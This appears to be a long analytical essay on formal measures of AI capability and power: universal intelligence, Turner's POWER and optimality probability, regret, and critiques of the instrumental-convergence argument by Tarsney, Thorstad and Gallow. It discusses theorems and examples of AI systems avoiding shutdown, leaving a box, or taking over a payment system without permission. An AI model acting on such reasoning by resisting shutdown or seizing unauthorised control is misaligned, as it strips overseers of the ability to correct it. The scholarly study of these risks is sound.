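Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue on similar grounds that benchmark averages do not measure capabilities. They hold that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and that it lies in how a system's behaviour would vary with its circumstances. An engineer measures fragility by varying the force on the glass and recording when it breaks. A benchmark average is more like the share of a hundred assorted knocks that the glass survived, which would depend as much on the knocks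 as on the glass.

Their method starts with a hypothesis about which circumstances matter, for example that distance affects whether a courier delivers a package. The tester measures distance with a map, independently of how the couriers perform. She then varies the distance and records how the chance of delivery changes. She can use the resulting curve to predict deliveries to addresses that were not in the test.

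Voudouris and colleagues make the same complaint about item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same table of right and wrong answers, so it never measures difficulty independently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes newer methods that avoid this by rating each task's demands against a written scale, so the estimates do not depend on which other systems took the test.

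Υ is less exposed to this criticism than a benchmark average. It covers environments the agent will never meet, with a separate V(π, μ) for each environment. Together these values completely describe how the agent's success would vary with its circumstances, but Υ adds them up, which loses most of that information. Plotting reward against K would keep more of it, and K does not depend on any agent's results. However, complexity is not the same as difficulty, so K may not be the circumstance that matters.

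An agent can also score low because it doesn't do a task it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* found that predictions of performance improved when they included propensities as well as capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. More capability helps, or at least does no harm, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. A courier, for example, might ride into a flood if it has too little caution or stay home in drizzle if it has too much.

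Υ cannot separate the two because it counts only the reward obtained. Ben would score the same whether he cannot read the label or will not. Legg and Hutter accept this because they regard intelligence that an agent never applies as unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is fair for measuring how much a system achieves as it is, but a low Υ is weak evidence that the system could achieve little with a different inclination.

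An agent's score also depends on how the tester records results. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the operations and scales people choose to measure it with. For example, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points when Epoch's work tasks are marked by points, but all six models score zero when the tasks are marked pass or fail against the standard for employees, because none of them met it on any task.

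## How the two scores are related, and how to combine them

A situation score measures one situation under the best possible policy. An agent score measures a particular agent's policy, averaged over many situations. The choice of policy and the choice between one situation and many are independent, so there are four kinds of score. The table gives Ben's numbers under the original rules of the courier's town, where the job ends at the first delivery.

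| | One situation (the market square) | Average over situations (square and yard) |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Situation score, such as POWER: 0.84 | Upper bound on agent scores: 0.57 |
| Ben's policy | Combined score: 0.3 | Agent score, such as universal intelligence: 0.3 |

The *combined score* is the value a particular agent attains from a particular situation, averaged over goals. Judging whether a crude program could move a bank's money requires this kind of score.

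The upper bound is harder to define, because "the best policy" can mean the best single policy for all goals together or the best policy for each goal in turn. In the courier's town, Ida reaches the upper bound in both senses because the label tells her the goal, so a single policy can serve every goal. Universal intelligence has no such label. Even AIXI, which has the highest score of any single agent, starts without knowing its environment, so someone who knew each environment in advance and could pick a policy for each would score higher. POWER uses a separate policy for each goal, which gives the higher bound when the two differ.

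### What knowing the goal is worth

Suppose rain washes the labels off the parcels. A courier at the square who always rides to the bakery now averages 0.3, and one who always rides to the clinic, or always to the school, averages 0.27. The best policy available is now to always ride to the bakery, as Ben does, so Ida, who scored 0.84 with labels, can average at most 0.3.

The loss can be zero, but knowing the goal can never make the best attainable average worse. The proof is short.

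1. Take any policy π, any goal R and a situation s. Optimal value is the highest value any policy reaches, so V(π, s, R) ≤ V\*(s, R).
2. Average both sides over goals. The left side is still no larger than the right.
3. This holds for every policy, so it holds for the one with the highest average.

In symbols:

max over policies of [ average over goals of V(π, s, R) ] ≤ average over goals of [ max over policies of V(π, s, R) ]

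The two sides are equal when one policy is optimal for every goal with nonzero weight, as at the harbour yard, where there is only one street to take.

In an example with infinitely many goals, an agent stands in a hall with two doors. It must walk through one, which locks behind it. Each room gives a fixed reward per step, a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the other room's. An agent that knows both rewards takes the better room and averages 2/3, by the n/(n + 1) rule. An agent that doesn't know the rewards and can't learn them averages 1/2, whichever door it takes. Knowing the goal therefore raises the average reward by 1/6 per step.

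The ability to learn makes a large difference. If the doors stay open and the agent notices the reward in each room, it can spend one step in each and then stay in the better one. With γ = 0.9 it averages 0.635 per step, only about 0.03 less than an agent that knew its goal from the start. Under universal intelligence, every agent likewise starts without knowing its goal and can learn about it from the rewards it receives.

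Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, gives the gap a name and a formula:

value of reward information = average optimal value − optimal value for the average reward function

The average reward function gives each state its average reward across goals. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the policy visits each state, so averaging this value over goals gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. The best policy for the average reward function is therefore also best for an agent that will never learn its goal. Turner uses the inequality above to prove that the value of reward information is never negative. The thesis measures this value in total discounted reward, so the 1/6 per step in the two rooms becomes 1.5 at γ = 0.9.

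Turner leaves open the question of when this value is small. For independent uniform rewards, it can be calculated from POWER. A policy chosen without knowing the goal then scores 1/2 from any state, so the value of reward information per step is POWER minus 1/2. An agent therefore benefits more from knowing its goal in states with higher POWER. The value is 0 in the dead end, about 0.09 in the middle state and 1/6 in the free state.

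### Goals that become known later

Many agents are between these extremes. A taxi driver without a passenger does not know her next destination, but she soon will, and meanwhile she can wait where she can quickly reach many likely customers. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse an agent of this kind. A person tells it the complete reward function at some time t, and until then it has no means of learning more. From then on it acts perfectly. They prove that its expected value per step is the average of a sum with two parts:

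(1 − γ) × discounted average reward up to time t + γ^(t+1) × POWER of the state at time t

Suppose the agent, with γ = 0.9, waits in either the dead end or the free state and learns its goal at t = 5. It collects 0.234 while waiting in either place. POWER then adds 0.266 in the dead end and 0.354 in the free state, for totals of 0.5 and 0.589. The free state's advantage is 0.089, compared with 0.15 if the agent had learned its goal at t = 0.

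When the average reward is the same in every state, as it is here, the agent should choose where to wait by discounted POWER alone. If the agent never learns its goal, POWER doesn't matter and the agent can only maximise the average reward. The result also covers an agent that has a fixed chance p of learning its goal at each step. Such an agent can plan as if the reward in each state were (1 − p) times the state's average reward plus p times its average optimal value, with a discount rate of (1 − p)γ.

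POWER can therefore be used to measure the value of a position to an agent that will learn its goal there and then make no mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot affect when it learns its goal, so it does not cover a driver who could switch off her radio.

### Average regret

An agent may know its goal and still choose badly. Its *regret* for a goal is the optimal value minus the value it attains. Averaging over goals, for one situation and one goal distribution, gives an identity:

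situation score = combined score + average regret

In the example of the two locked rooms, suppose an agent knows both rewards but picks the worse room 20 per cent of the time. The better room gives an average reward of 2/3 and the worse one 1/3. The agent scores 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, and its average regret is 0.067. The agent's score and its average regret add up to the situation score of 2/3.

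The identity follows from the definition of regret, so it holds for any agent and is not evidence about any of them. It is useful for working out how much of a gain in the situation score is offset by regret. When Ben moves from the yard to the square, for instance, his average regret rises from 0 to 0.54, which cancels the whole gain.

Average regret does not distinguish between causes of loss. In the two rooms, an agent that cannot learn the rewards and an agent that knows them but tosses a coin both have a regret of 1/6. An agent that misreads its information and always takes the worse room scores 1/3, which is less than it would score if it knew nothing.

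Like POWER, regret depends on the scale of the rewards. Turner therefore proposes *proportional regret*:

(optimal value − value attained) / (optimal value − lowest possible value)

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change this fraction. It is 0 for the better room and 1 for the worse one, so the agent with a 20 per cent error rate has an average proportional regret of 0.2.

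For any policy, the proportional regrets for a goal and its exact reverse add up to 1. If both goals are possible, a policy that cannot adapt to the goal must lose at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. Turner calls this a no-free-lunch theorem. The bound applies to the worst case, so a fixed policy can still have a low average regret if most of the weight is on one goal.

A later correction can limit the worst case too. Suppose a supervisor switches the agent to an optimal policy after t steps, and the agent has stayed where it can be sure of returning to its starting state within k steps. Its proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k). With γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10, it loses no more than about 10 per cent of the attainable value, whatever the goal is. This guarantee no longer holds if the agent must choose between two locked rooms before the correction comes.

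### Why POWER plus regret does not give universal intelligence

The identity compares a perfect agent with an actual one in the same situation, with the same goals, weights and discounting. POWER and universal intelligence (Υ) differ in all of these, so the identity does not show that POWER equals intelligence plus regret. POWER discounts the rewards available from one state, while Υ covers every computable environment, favours simple ones and caps their total reward. The perfect agent used to define POWER also knows its goal, whereas an agent's Υ is lowered by any reward it loses while finding out its goal.

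We can write a matching identity for Υ by adding up over all environments:

weighted sum of optimal values = Υ(π) + weighted sum of regrets

The left side is the same number for every agent, and it is not the POWER of any state. A high Υ therefore means that an agent's total weighted regret is low. If that total is 0.01, the agent's regret in an environment with weight w is at most 0.01/w. For a weight of 1/2 the limit is 0.02, so the agent must do almost perfectly there. For a weight of 1/1,024 the limit is about 10, which rules out nothing because total reward never exceeds 1. An agent could therefore be close to the maximum of Υ and still achieve nothing in the environment that someone cares about, if that environment has a low weight.

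To find out how an agent would do in a given situation, one has to put the agent in the formula for that situation.

### A person facing a dozen soldiers

Turner also reached this conclusion, by looking for cases where average optimal value gives the wrong answer. In a short talk on 28 June 2020, which he posted as TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong, he asked the audience to imagine a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. According to average optimal value, this person probably still has a lot of power. Turner argued that human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone watching. For almost any goal, the optimal policy begins with those twitches and then pursues the goal.

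One reader of the transcript was baffled by this, and another pointed to epilepsy as evidence that a sight alone can disable a brain. But the argument does not depend on the twitches existing. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a lottery. Some policy has you choose the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to say you have the power to win.

The talk's remedy is to replace the best policy with the one a particular algorithm produces from a history of observations and a goal. To measure a person's power, we imagine an algorithm of roughly human ability with that person's history, give it many goals, and average how well it does. The algorithm would not find the twitches for any of these goals, so the person facing the soldiers has little power.

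Turner saw a further advantage in this. If the universe allows each person only one course of action, it is hard to say what else anyone could have done. But we can still treat the person as running an algorithm and ask what that algorithm would have produced for a different goal.

### Suboptimal POWER

An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* turns the remedy into a definition. Turner and colleagues introduce a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. *Suboptimal POWER* is then

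POWER_pol(s) = average over R of [ (1 − γ) × expected V(pol(R), next state, R) ]

where the next state is the one that the policy's first action leads to. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, this equals ordinary POWER. Otherwise it is a combined score, rescaled in the same way as POWER and without the reward for the present state.

In their example environment, the number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start, half the actions lead to a left branch and half to a right branch. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. The agent stays in whichever final state it reaches, and γ is 1, so only the reward there matters.

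Turner and colleagues follow an agent that can test actions in a simulator. At first it knows nothing and acts at random. It soon learns how to reach every final state except the two that depend on a single action each. In principle it could learn about those as well, but not in any reasonable amount of time. With uniform rewards, the n/(n + 1) rule gives these scores:

| Agent | From the start | From the left branch | From the right branch |
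|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cannot find the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Perfect | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The ranking of the two branches reverses between the last two rows. If an agent must choose a branch before it learns its goal, a perfect agent should go right, where it can choose from three final states. An agent that cannot find the rare actions should go left, because it knows how to reach only one outcome on the right. Its average regret is 0 on the left and 1/4 on the right. Choosing the branch with higher POWER would lower what this agent achieves by 1/6 on average.

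An agent can therefore gain power in two ways, by moving to a better position or by improving pol. If the agent discovered the two rare actions, the score at the start would rise from 3/4 to 5/6 without the agent moving.

The formal version is narrower than the one in the talk because the function pol takes no history of observations. The policy it returns depends only on the current state, whereas the algorithm in the talk uses the history to improve its policy as it learns. Turner and colleagues represent learning by replacing one pol with another. If an agent does not yet know how to act well in a branch but would quickly learn on arrival, its score does not reflect this until someone updates pol.

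### Agents without a place to put the goal

After the talk, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked how an agent with a good plan for leaving its box could gain power by leaving. Two other listeners questioned the remedy.

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that a learning algorithm is a function of a goal and a history. But the systems people deploy are usually the *results* of learning algorithms. A network trained on an Atari game maps the screen to joystick moves. It may have a goal somewhere in its weights, and changing some of them might change the goal, but it has no obvious input for a tester to give it a new one.

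Turner replied that the split between algorithm and goal can be a useful abstraction even where it is not literally true, and it may not be true of people. At that early stage, he saw it as a conceptual tool for understanding what people mean by power. He agreed that computing the score for a real system would require working out what its learning algorithm was and what it would mean to give it a different goal.

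The appendix shows that with independent uniform rewards, a trained Atari champion and a program that presses buttons at random both score 1/2 in every state of every game, because neither adapts its policy to the goal. The champion is much better at the game, but the score does not reflect this because almost none of the goals in the average resemble the one the champion learned.

A tester can avoid the problem by scoring the training process, which does take a reward function as an input. The score is meaningful, but it measures what developers could achieve by training new systems, not what the finished system could do with a different goal. Language models that accept instructions are more convenient to test, since a tester can change the instruction without changing the model. The score then measures what the model achieves on request, so a model that refuses some requests will score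 lower on them even if it could have carried them out. Filan's objection is therefore strongest for systems with a single built-in task. For other systems, the tester still has to say whose goals the input represents.

### Which policies an agent can find

Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, asked how to tell which policies are attainable. The remedy depends on the claim that a human could not find the twitches, but Pace had no good sense of how to define which solutions a human or an AI system could find. At some point a more capable system would be able to find surprising solutions, and it was unclear how to measure when.

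Turner suggested starting with an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, by Legg and Hutter's measure or an everyday standard, and giving it many different reward functions. Limiting the history it receives or stopping its search after a certain time could keep its abilities realistic. He said he had no clean answers yet.

This reply works if someone has specified an algorithm, because the findable policies are then the ones it returns, and "findable" needs no separate definition. But a level of intelligence does not specify an algorithm. Two agents can have the same Υ even if only one knows the rare actions in the right branch, because that environment may have a tiny weight or the other agent may make up the difference in other environments. The two agents would then have different combined scores in the same state.

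The search limit can also determine which branch scores higher. It hardly matters in the original example, because no physically possible number of tests would cover a meaningful share of the actions, which number 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Suppose instead that the right branch has only 1,000 actions, two of them rare, and the agent can test some before it acts. The right branch scores about 0.53 if the agent tests 100 actions and about 0.73 if it tests 900. The left branch stays at 0.67, so the right branch overtakes it at just under 590 tests. The limit hardly matters for the soldiers either, because any plausible limit on a human's search excludes the twitches. But for an AI system that is given more computing time each year, the choice of limit could determine which of two positions counts as more powerful.

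## Which score supports the claim that AI systems would seek power

The best-known argument that AI systems would seek power is about choosing between positions. Steve Omohundro put it forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, before anyone had defined POWER. Nobody knows what a future system will want, but it could do little towards any goal once switched off, and money and computers would help with almost any goal. Bostrom's thesis is called *instrumental convergence* because agents with very different final goals have reason to use the same means. As a reason to worry about AI, the argument has five steps.

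1. A capable AI system will have final goals and will choose actions that serve them.
2. Some of its actions lead to positions from which it could achieve a wider range of goals.
3. For most final goals, those actions are the best ones.
4. Before they deploy a system, developers cannot be confident that its goals are among the exceptions.
5. A system with superhuman abilities that sought power would endanger humanity.

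Tarsney identifies steps 4 and 5 as the further premises that turn a claim about rational choice into a claim about catastrophe. Step 4 is the assumption that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals, and that it is hard to be sure we have given a system the right ones.

Step 2 requires a situation score because it compares the positions that different actions lead to. An agent score cannot be used for this comparison, because it is the same whichever action the agent is about to take. For example, we cannot work out from Ida's score of 0.57 which street leads to more addresses. An agent with very high universal intelligence probably picks good actions most of the time, but we would not know from its score whether seizing power is one of them.

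Showing that a position is useful for many goals is not enough for step 3, because it may not be the best choice for most of them. Step 3 also needs a definition of serving a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and considers whether accounts based on probability or on fit could support it. Turner and colleagues use expected total reward.

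### Power-seeking actions and optimal actions

Turner and colleagues define steps 2 and 3 separately. One action *seeks more POWER* than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. The definition only compares actions with each other. Staying alive with a few options seeks more POWER than dying, and staying alive with many options seeks even more.

The *optimality probability* of an action is the share of goals, by weight, for which some optimal policy takes it. If two actions are both optimal for a goal, the goal counts towards both.

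The courier is at the market square, in the version of the town where a correct delivery brings a reward at every step from then on. She can ride to the bakery or to the bridge, which leads to the clinic and the school.

| Street from the square | POWER, all deliveries pay 1 | POWER, bakery pays 10 | Optimality probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the bakery | 0.33 | 3.33 | 1/3 |
| To the bridge | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2/3 |

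When all deliveries pay the same, the street to the bridge scores higher on both measures. When the bakery pays 10, the street to the bakery leads to more POWER, but it is still the best street for only one parcel in three. Raising the bakery's reward doesn't change any courier's route, so it can't change the optimality probabilities.

### A more powerful state that most goals avoid

The two measures can also disagree when all rewards have the same scale. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small environment in which every state has an independent uniform reward. They set γ to 1, which they treat as the limit for increasingly patient agents. Their numbers also apply to the following example. A hiker looking for a place to settle can go north to a cabin, where she can stay for good or walk on to a crossroads. From the crossroads she can settle by a lake or in a forest, but she can't go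 back to the cabin. She can also start by going north-east, straight to the crossroads.

| First move | Places where she can still settle | POWER of the next state | Optimality probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, to the cabin | Cabin, lake, forest | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| North-east, to the crossroads | Lake, forest | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The POWER figures follow from the n/(n + 1) rule, with three places to choose from in one case and two in the other. But the hiker should go north only if the cabin is the best of the three places, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the rest, the lake or the forest is best, and going through the cabin gets her there a step later. As γ approaches 1, the delay has less effect on her average reward, but the direct route remains slightly better.

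The averages give the opposite result because they reflect how much each goal gains or loses. When the cabin is the best place, it beats the next best by 1/4 on average. That gain applies to a third of the goals, so it raises the mean by 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. The other two thirds of the goals lose only a single step, which doesn't affect the long-run average. Optimality probability doesn't reflect the size of these gains and losses. Turner and colleagues compare the difference between the two scores to that between a mean and a median.

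Turner also makes this point in practical terms in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he argues that states with high power are sometimes too far out of the way to be worth visiting for most goals. Control of a national power grid, for example, would help with many projects, but it isn't worth seeking just to make a cup of tea. An argument that only shows that an action leads to higher POWER therefore establishes step 2 but not step 3.

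### What the theorems prove

The main theorems of Turner and colleagues describe choices in which an action that leaves more options does tend to be optimal. Suppose one road leads to a single final state and another leads to a separate region with three. Whenever the single state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of a state in the region makes the other road best. The theorems generalise this to actions that lead to separate parts of an environment. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other. The same holds for POWER. The theorems therefore don't require rewards to be independent and uniform, although they count every rearrangement equally. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave,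 so for most rearrangements a sufficiently patient agent does best by avoiding it. The hiker's paths, by contrast, share two of their three destinations, so knowing where she is likely to settle doesn't tell us which path she will take.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that an agent does not have to be optimal to tend to seek power. Its decisions only need to be *retargetable*, meaning that rearranging its goal can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and death has the highest utility in only two of them. The result also covers some procedures that learn by trial and error and one that picks an outcome at random, but not a procedure that makes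 the same choice whatever its goal. If the larger set has n times as many outcomes, the theorem can often show that at least n times as many rearrangements of the goal favour that set.

The agent's ability still matters because it affects whether anyone can retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere has no effect on it. An algorithm that can explore further may stay for a key under one reward function and leave to fetch a sword when the rewards for the two items are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions.

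Retargetability here is a property of the training process rather than the finished system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that "tends to" in these theorems refers to a range of objectives and doesn't describe any fixed agent.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney tries to show that power is useful under weaker assumptions about goals and environments. His agents care about final outcomes and do not have to collect rewards along the way. A position gives more power if it offers a wider set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. He models ignorance about goals by treating them as random, and his "random agent" maximises expected utility for one of these goals.

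Suppose this agent can go to one of two positions, and the first offers every lottery that the second does, plus some others. For any goal, the best lottery in the second position is also available in the first, so the first is never worse. For some goals, one of the extra lotteries is better, and the agent goes to the first position. For the rest, the positions are equally good, and it picks at random. It therefore chooses the first position more than half the time. If the first position's set of lotteries extends the second's in every direction, as having more money might, the agent chooses the first with probability 1.

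This applies to survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing. It also applies to free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

These results may seem too obvious to be interesting, since power is useful by definition if it means being able to pursue one's ends with no downside, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping the desires they have, which falls well short of seeking power over people. Tarsney replies that his results also have implications for cases where there is a downside. If the wider set extends the narrower one in every direction, any agent with preferences would accept a small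 enough risk of a bad outcome to get the wider set.

Most real choices close off some options and open up others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that ignorance about goals cannot always settle such cases. His example has four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each.

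| Agent's utilities | Expected utility from ruling one out | Expected utility from raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection against the one it dislikes, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants to make that one more likely. If the four utilities are independent and uniform, both positions have an average optimal value of exactly 0.6. Ignorance about agents' goals gives us no basis for saying which kind of agent is more common, so no complete ranking of positions can predict what a random agent would prefer in every case. POWER can assign every state a number only because the modeller has already chosen a goal distribution.

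The case is stronger for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have whatever it wants most, so no position is better for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as good. An agent with a real chance of getting it would be tempted to try under most goals, unless trying meant giving up a great deal or its prospects were already excellent. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and seeking power can mean giving up a quiet private life. He thinks the convergence thesis may predict little in such a world. Whether an AI system could obtain near-absolute power is a separate question.

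The best reply to Tarsney is that developers do not draw goals at random. He considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, and suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. But a developer who has trained a system to accept human oversight does know something about it, and may therefore have reason to think an aversion more likely. Tarsney accepts that he has not shown that the goals of real systems are anything like random, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be. His theorem is therefore most useful as a starting point, to be revised using evidence about how a system was trained. That evidence would have to be strong, though, because, as Tarsney points out, even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

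### How much power the risk argument needs

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a general tendency to seek some power would not be enough. He distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
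- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad holds that the risk argument needs the third claim. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even people who do rob banks rarely want to rule the world.

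The formal work partly answers the point about the bank. A reward function is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so robbery is not optimal for an agent that cares enough about the law. Optimality probability therefore already accounts for scruples, if some goals in the distribution include them. But it does not measure how much power agents without scruples would seek, because it counts a goal that favours keeping a spare battery the same as one that favours taking over a country.

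One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they are mainly about avoiding shutdown. In his view, this explains why a system that was already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. The theorems are somewhat more relevant than that, because they cover goals of every kind, including harmless ones that an agent could pursue better by staying switched on. But resisting shutdown is still far from taking control of the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand whether seeking POWER tends to disempower others. It need not, as Tarsney illustrates with friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others.

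### Counting sheep

Another objection concerns how the theorems count options. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most rearrangements of a reward function favour going there. Either this is true of real agents, and developers have an easy way to make them safe, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much the same. In the second case, Thorstad argues, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state either.

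The best answer is to accept that the agent would see through Dreamland, and to count two states as different options only if some goal could depend on the difference. If no goal in the distribution distinguishes between counting 100 sheep and counting 101, those states should share a reward, just as the lamp states did when the lamp didn't matter. For agents that care only about the outside world, Dreamland then counts as one option, while staying active still counts as many because it can lead to different results in that world. This resolves the dilemma, but it requires a substantive assumption about what the agent's goals are likely to concern, which the theorems do not provide.

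### Whether the agent could easily have had other goals

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to avoid becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, he argues, a system with good training data and some capacity for moral learning might be very unlikely to end up with values that favour disempowering people.

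Turner and colleagues similarly concede that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state, so their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

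But the analogy with the old lady leaves out an important possibility. A system that doesn't value harming people might still harm them because it gives their interests too little weight. Thorstad calls this "catastrophic underweighting" elsewhere in the paper, and thinks advanced systems are unlikely to go so badly wrong. To illustrate, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

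The GPT-4o example shows that the model could recognise an obvious wrong when someone described it. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do during a long task in which taking control was useful and nobody had asked about it. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and the example mostly bears on understanding. Still, Thorstad is right that the theorems can't establish how likely bad motivation is. Evidence about that has to come from how developers train systems and how the systems then behave.

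### What the argument must state

A sound version of the argument has to specify the goal distribution, the options open to the agent, and how well the agent can use them. Suppose, for example, that a company's purchasing program could take over the whole payment system without permission. Some of the goals its training might have produced give no weight to permission. Under these goals, staying with its own account is worth 0.5, asking for wider access is worth 0.7, and taking control is worth 1 if it works and 0 if someone stops it. Under the other goals, taking control is never the best choice.

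| Share of goals that give permission no weight | Can it ask for access? | Chance that taking control works | Share of goals for which taking control is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | Yes | 60% | 0% |
| 50% | No | 60% | 50% |

The payment system and what a perfect agent could do with it are the same in every row. The first two rows differ only in the goal distribution, which has to be justified by evidence about training and behaviour. In the third row, a less skilful program does better by asking. A similar reversal occurred in the environment with two rare actions, where an agent that couldn't find them did better in the branch with lower POWER. In the last row, removing the option to ask makes taking control the best choice again for half the goals, although the program is no more skilful and has the same possible goals.

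## Which score supports the claim that capable AI systems would gain power

An AI system may be unable to take control even if doing so would serve most of the goals it might have. The claim that capable systems would gain power therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that they would seek it. High test scores are not enough, because gaining power depends on a system's position as well as its capability, and an agent score averages over positions.

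### Stalin and the definition of intelligence

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a May 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

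The objection doesn't apply to universal intelligence, even though Patel's definition is nearly the same as Legg and Hutter's. An invented example shows why. An agent in a hall has to settle in one of the rooms off it. Each room gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An able agent compares all the rooms and takes the best, while a mediocre agent takes the best of a random half. The n/(n + 1) rule gives their average rewards.

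| Agent | Hall with 2 rooms | Hall with 8 rooms | Average over both halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 2/3 | 8/9 | 0.78 |
| Mediocre | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0.65 |

If the mediocre agent has the large hall and the able agent has the small one, the mediocre agent scores higher, 0.80 to 0.67. Stalin's position was like the large hall. It's unclear from Patel's phrase whether a person keeps his position when the domain changes. A dictator can get his way in domains as different as farming, publishing and war from the same position.

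Universal intelligence rules this out because it starts every agent both on the throne and in the dungeon. In the table, the able agent scores higher when the two starts are averaged. Stalin might still score well, since someone who reaches the top from an ordinary start has probably shown real skill at politics, and Patel calls the leaders he names very competent and clever. But what Stalin could do once he ruled the Soviet Union is weak evidence of his score.

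The averaging makes the score less useful for predicting power. The able agent scores 0.78 whichever hall it is in, so we can't use the score to tell whether it is about to get what it wants.

### A route and the skill to take it

Suppose the able agent's hall has a locked door with six more rooms behind it. If the agent gets the door open with probability q, and we ignore the time this takes, its average reward is

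2/3 + q × (8/9 − 2/3)

It overtakes the mediocre agent, which has all eight rooms, when q is above 0.6. An argument that a capable system would gain power therefore has to support a value for q, which depends on whether the system has a route from its present position to a better one and the skill to take that particular route. If there is no door, q is 0 for every agent. If there is a door, a high agent score is some evidence that the agent could open it, but only weak evidence if the test environments contained nothing like picking a lock or persuading a caretaker.

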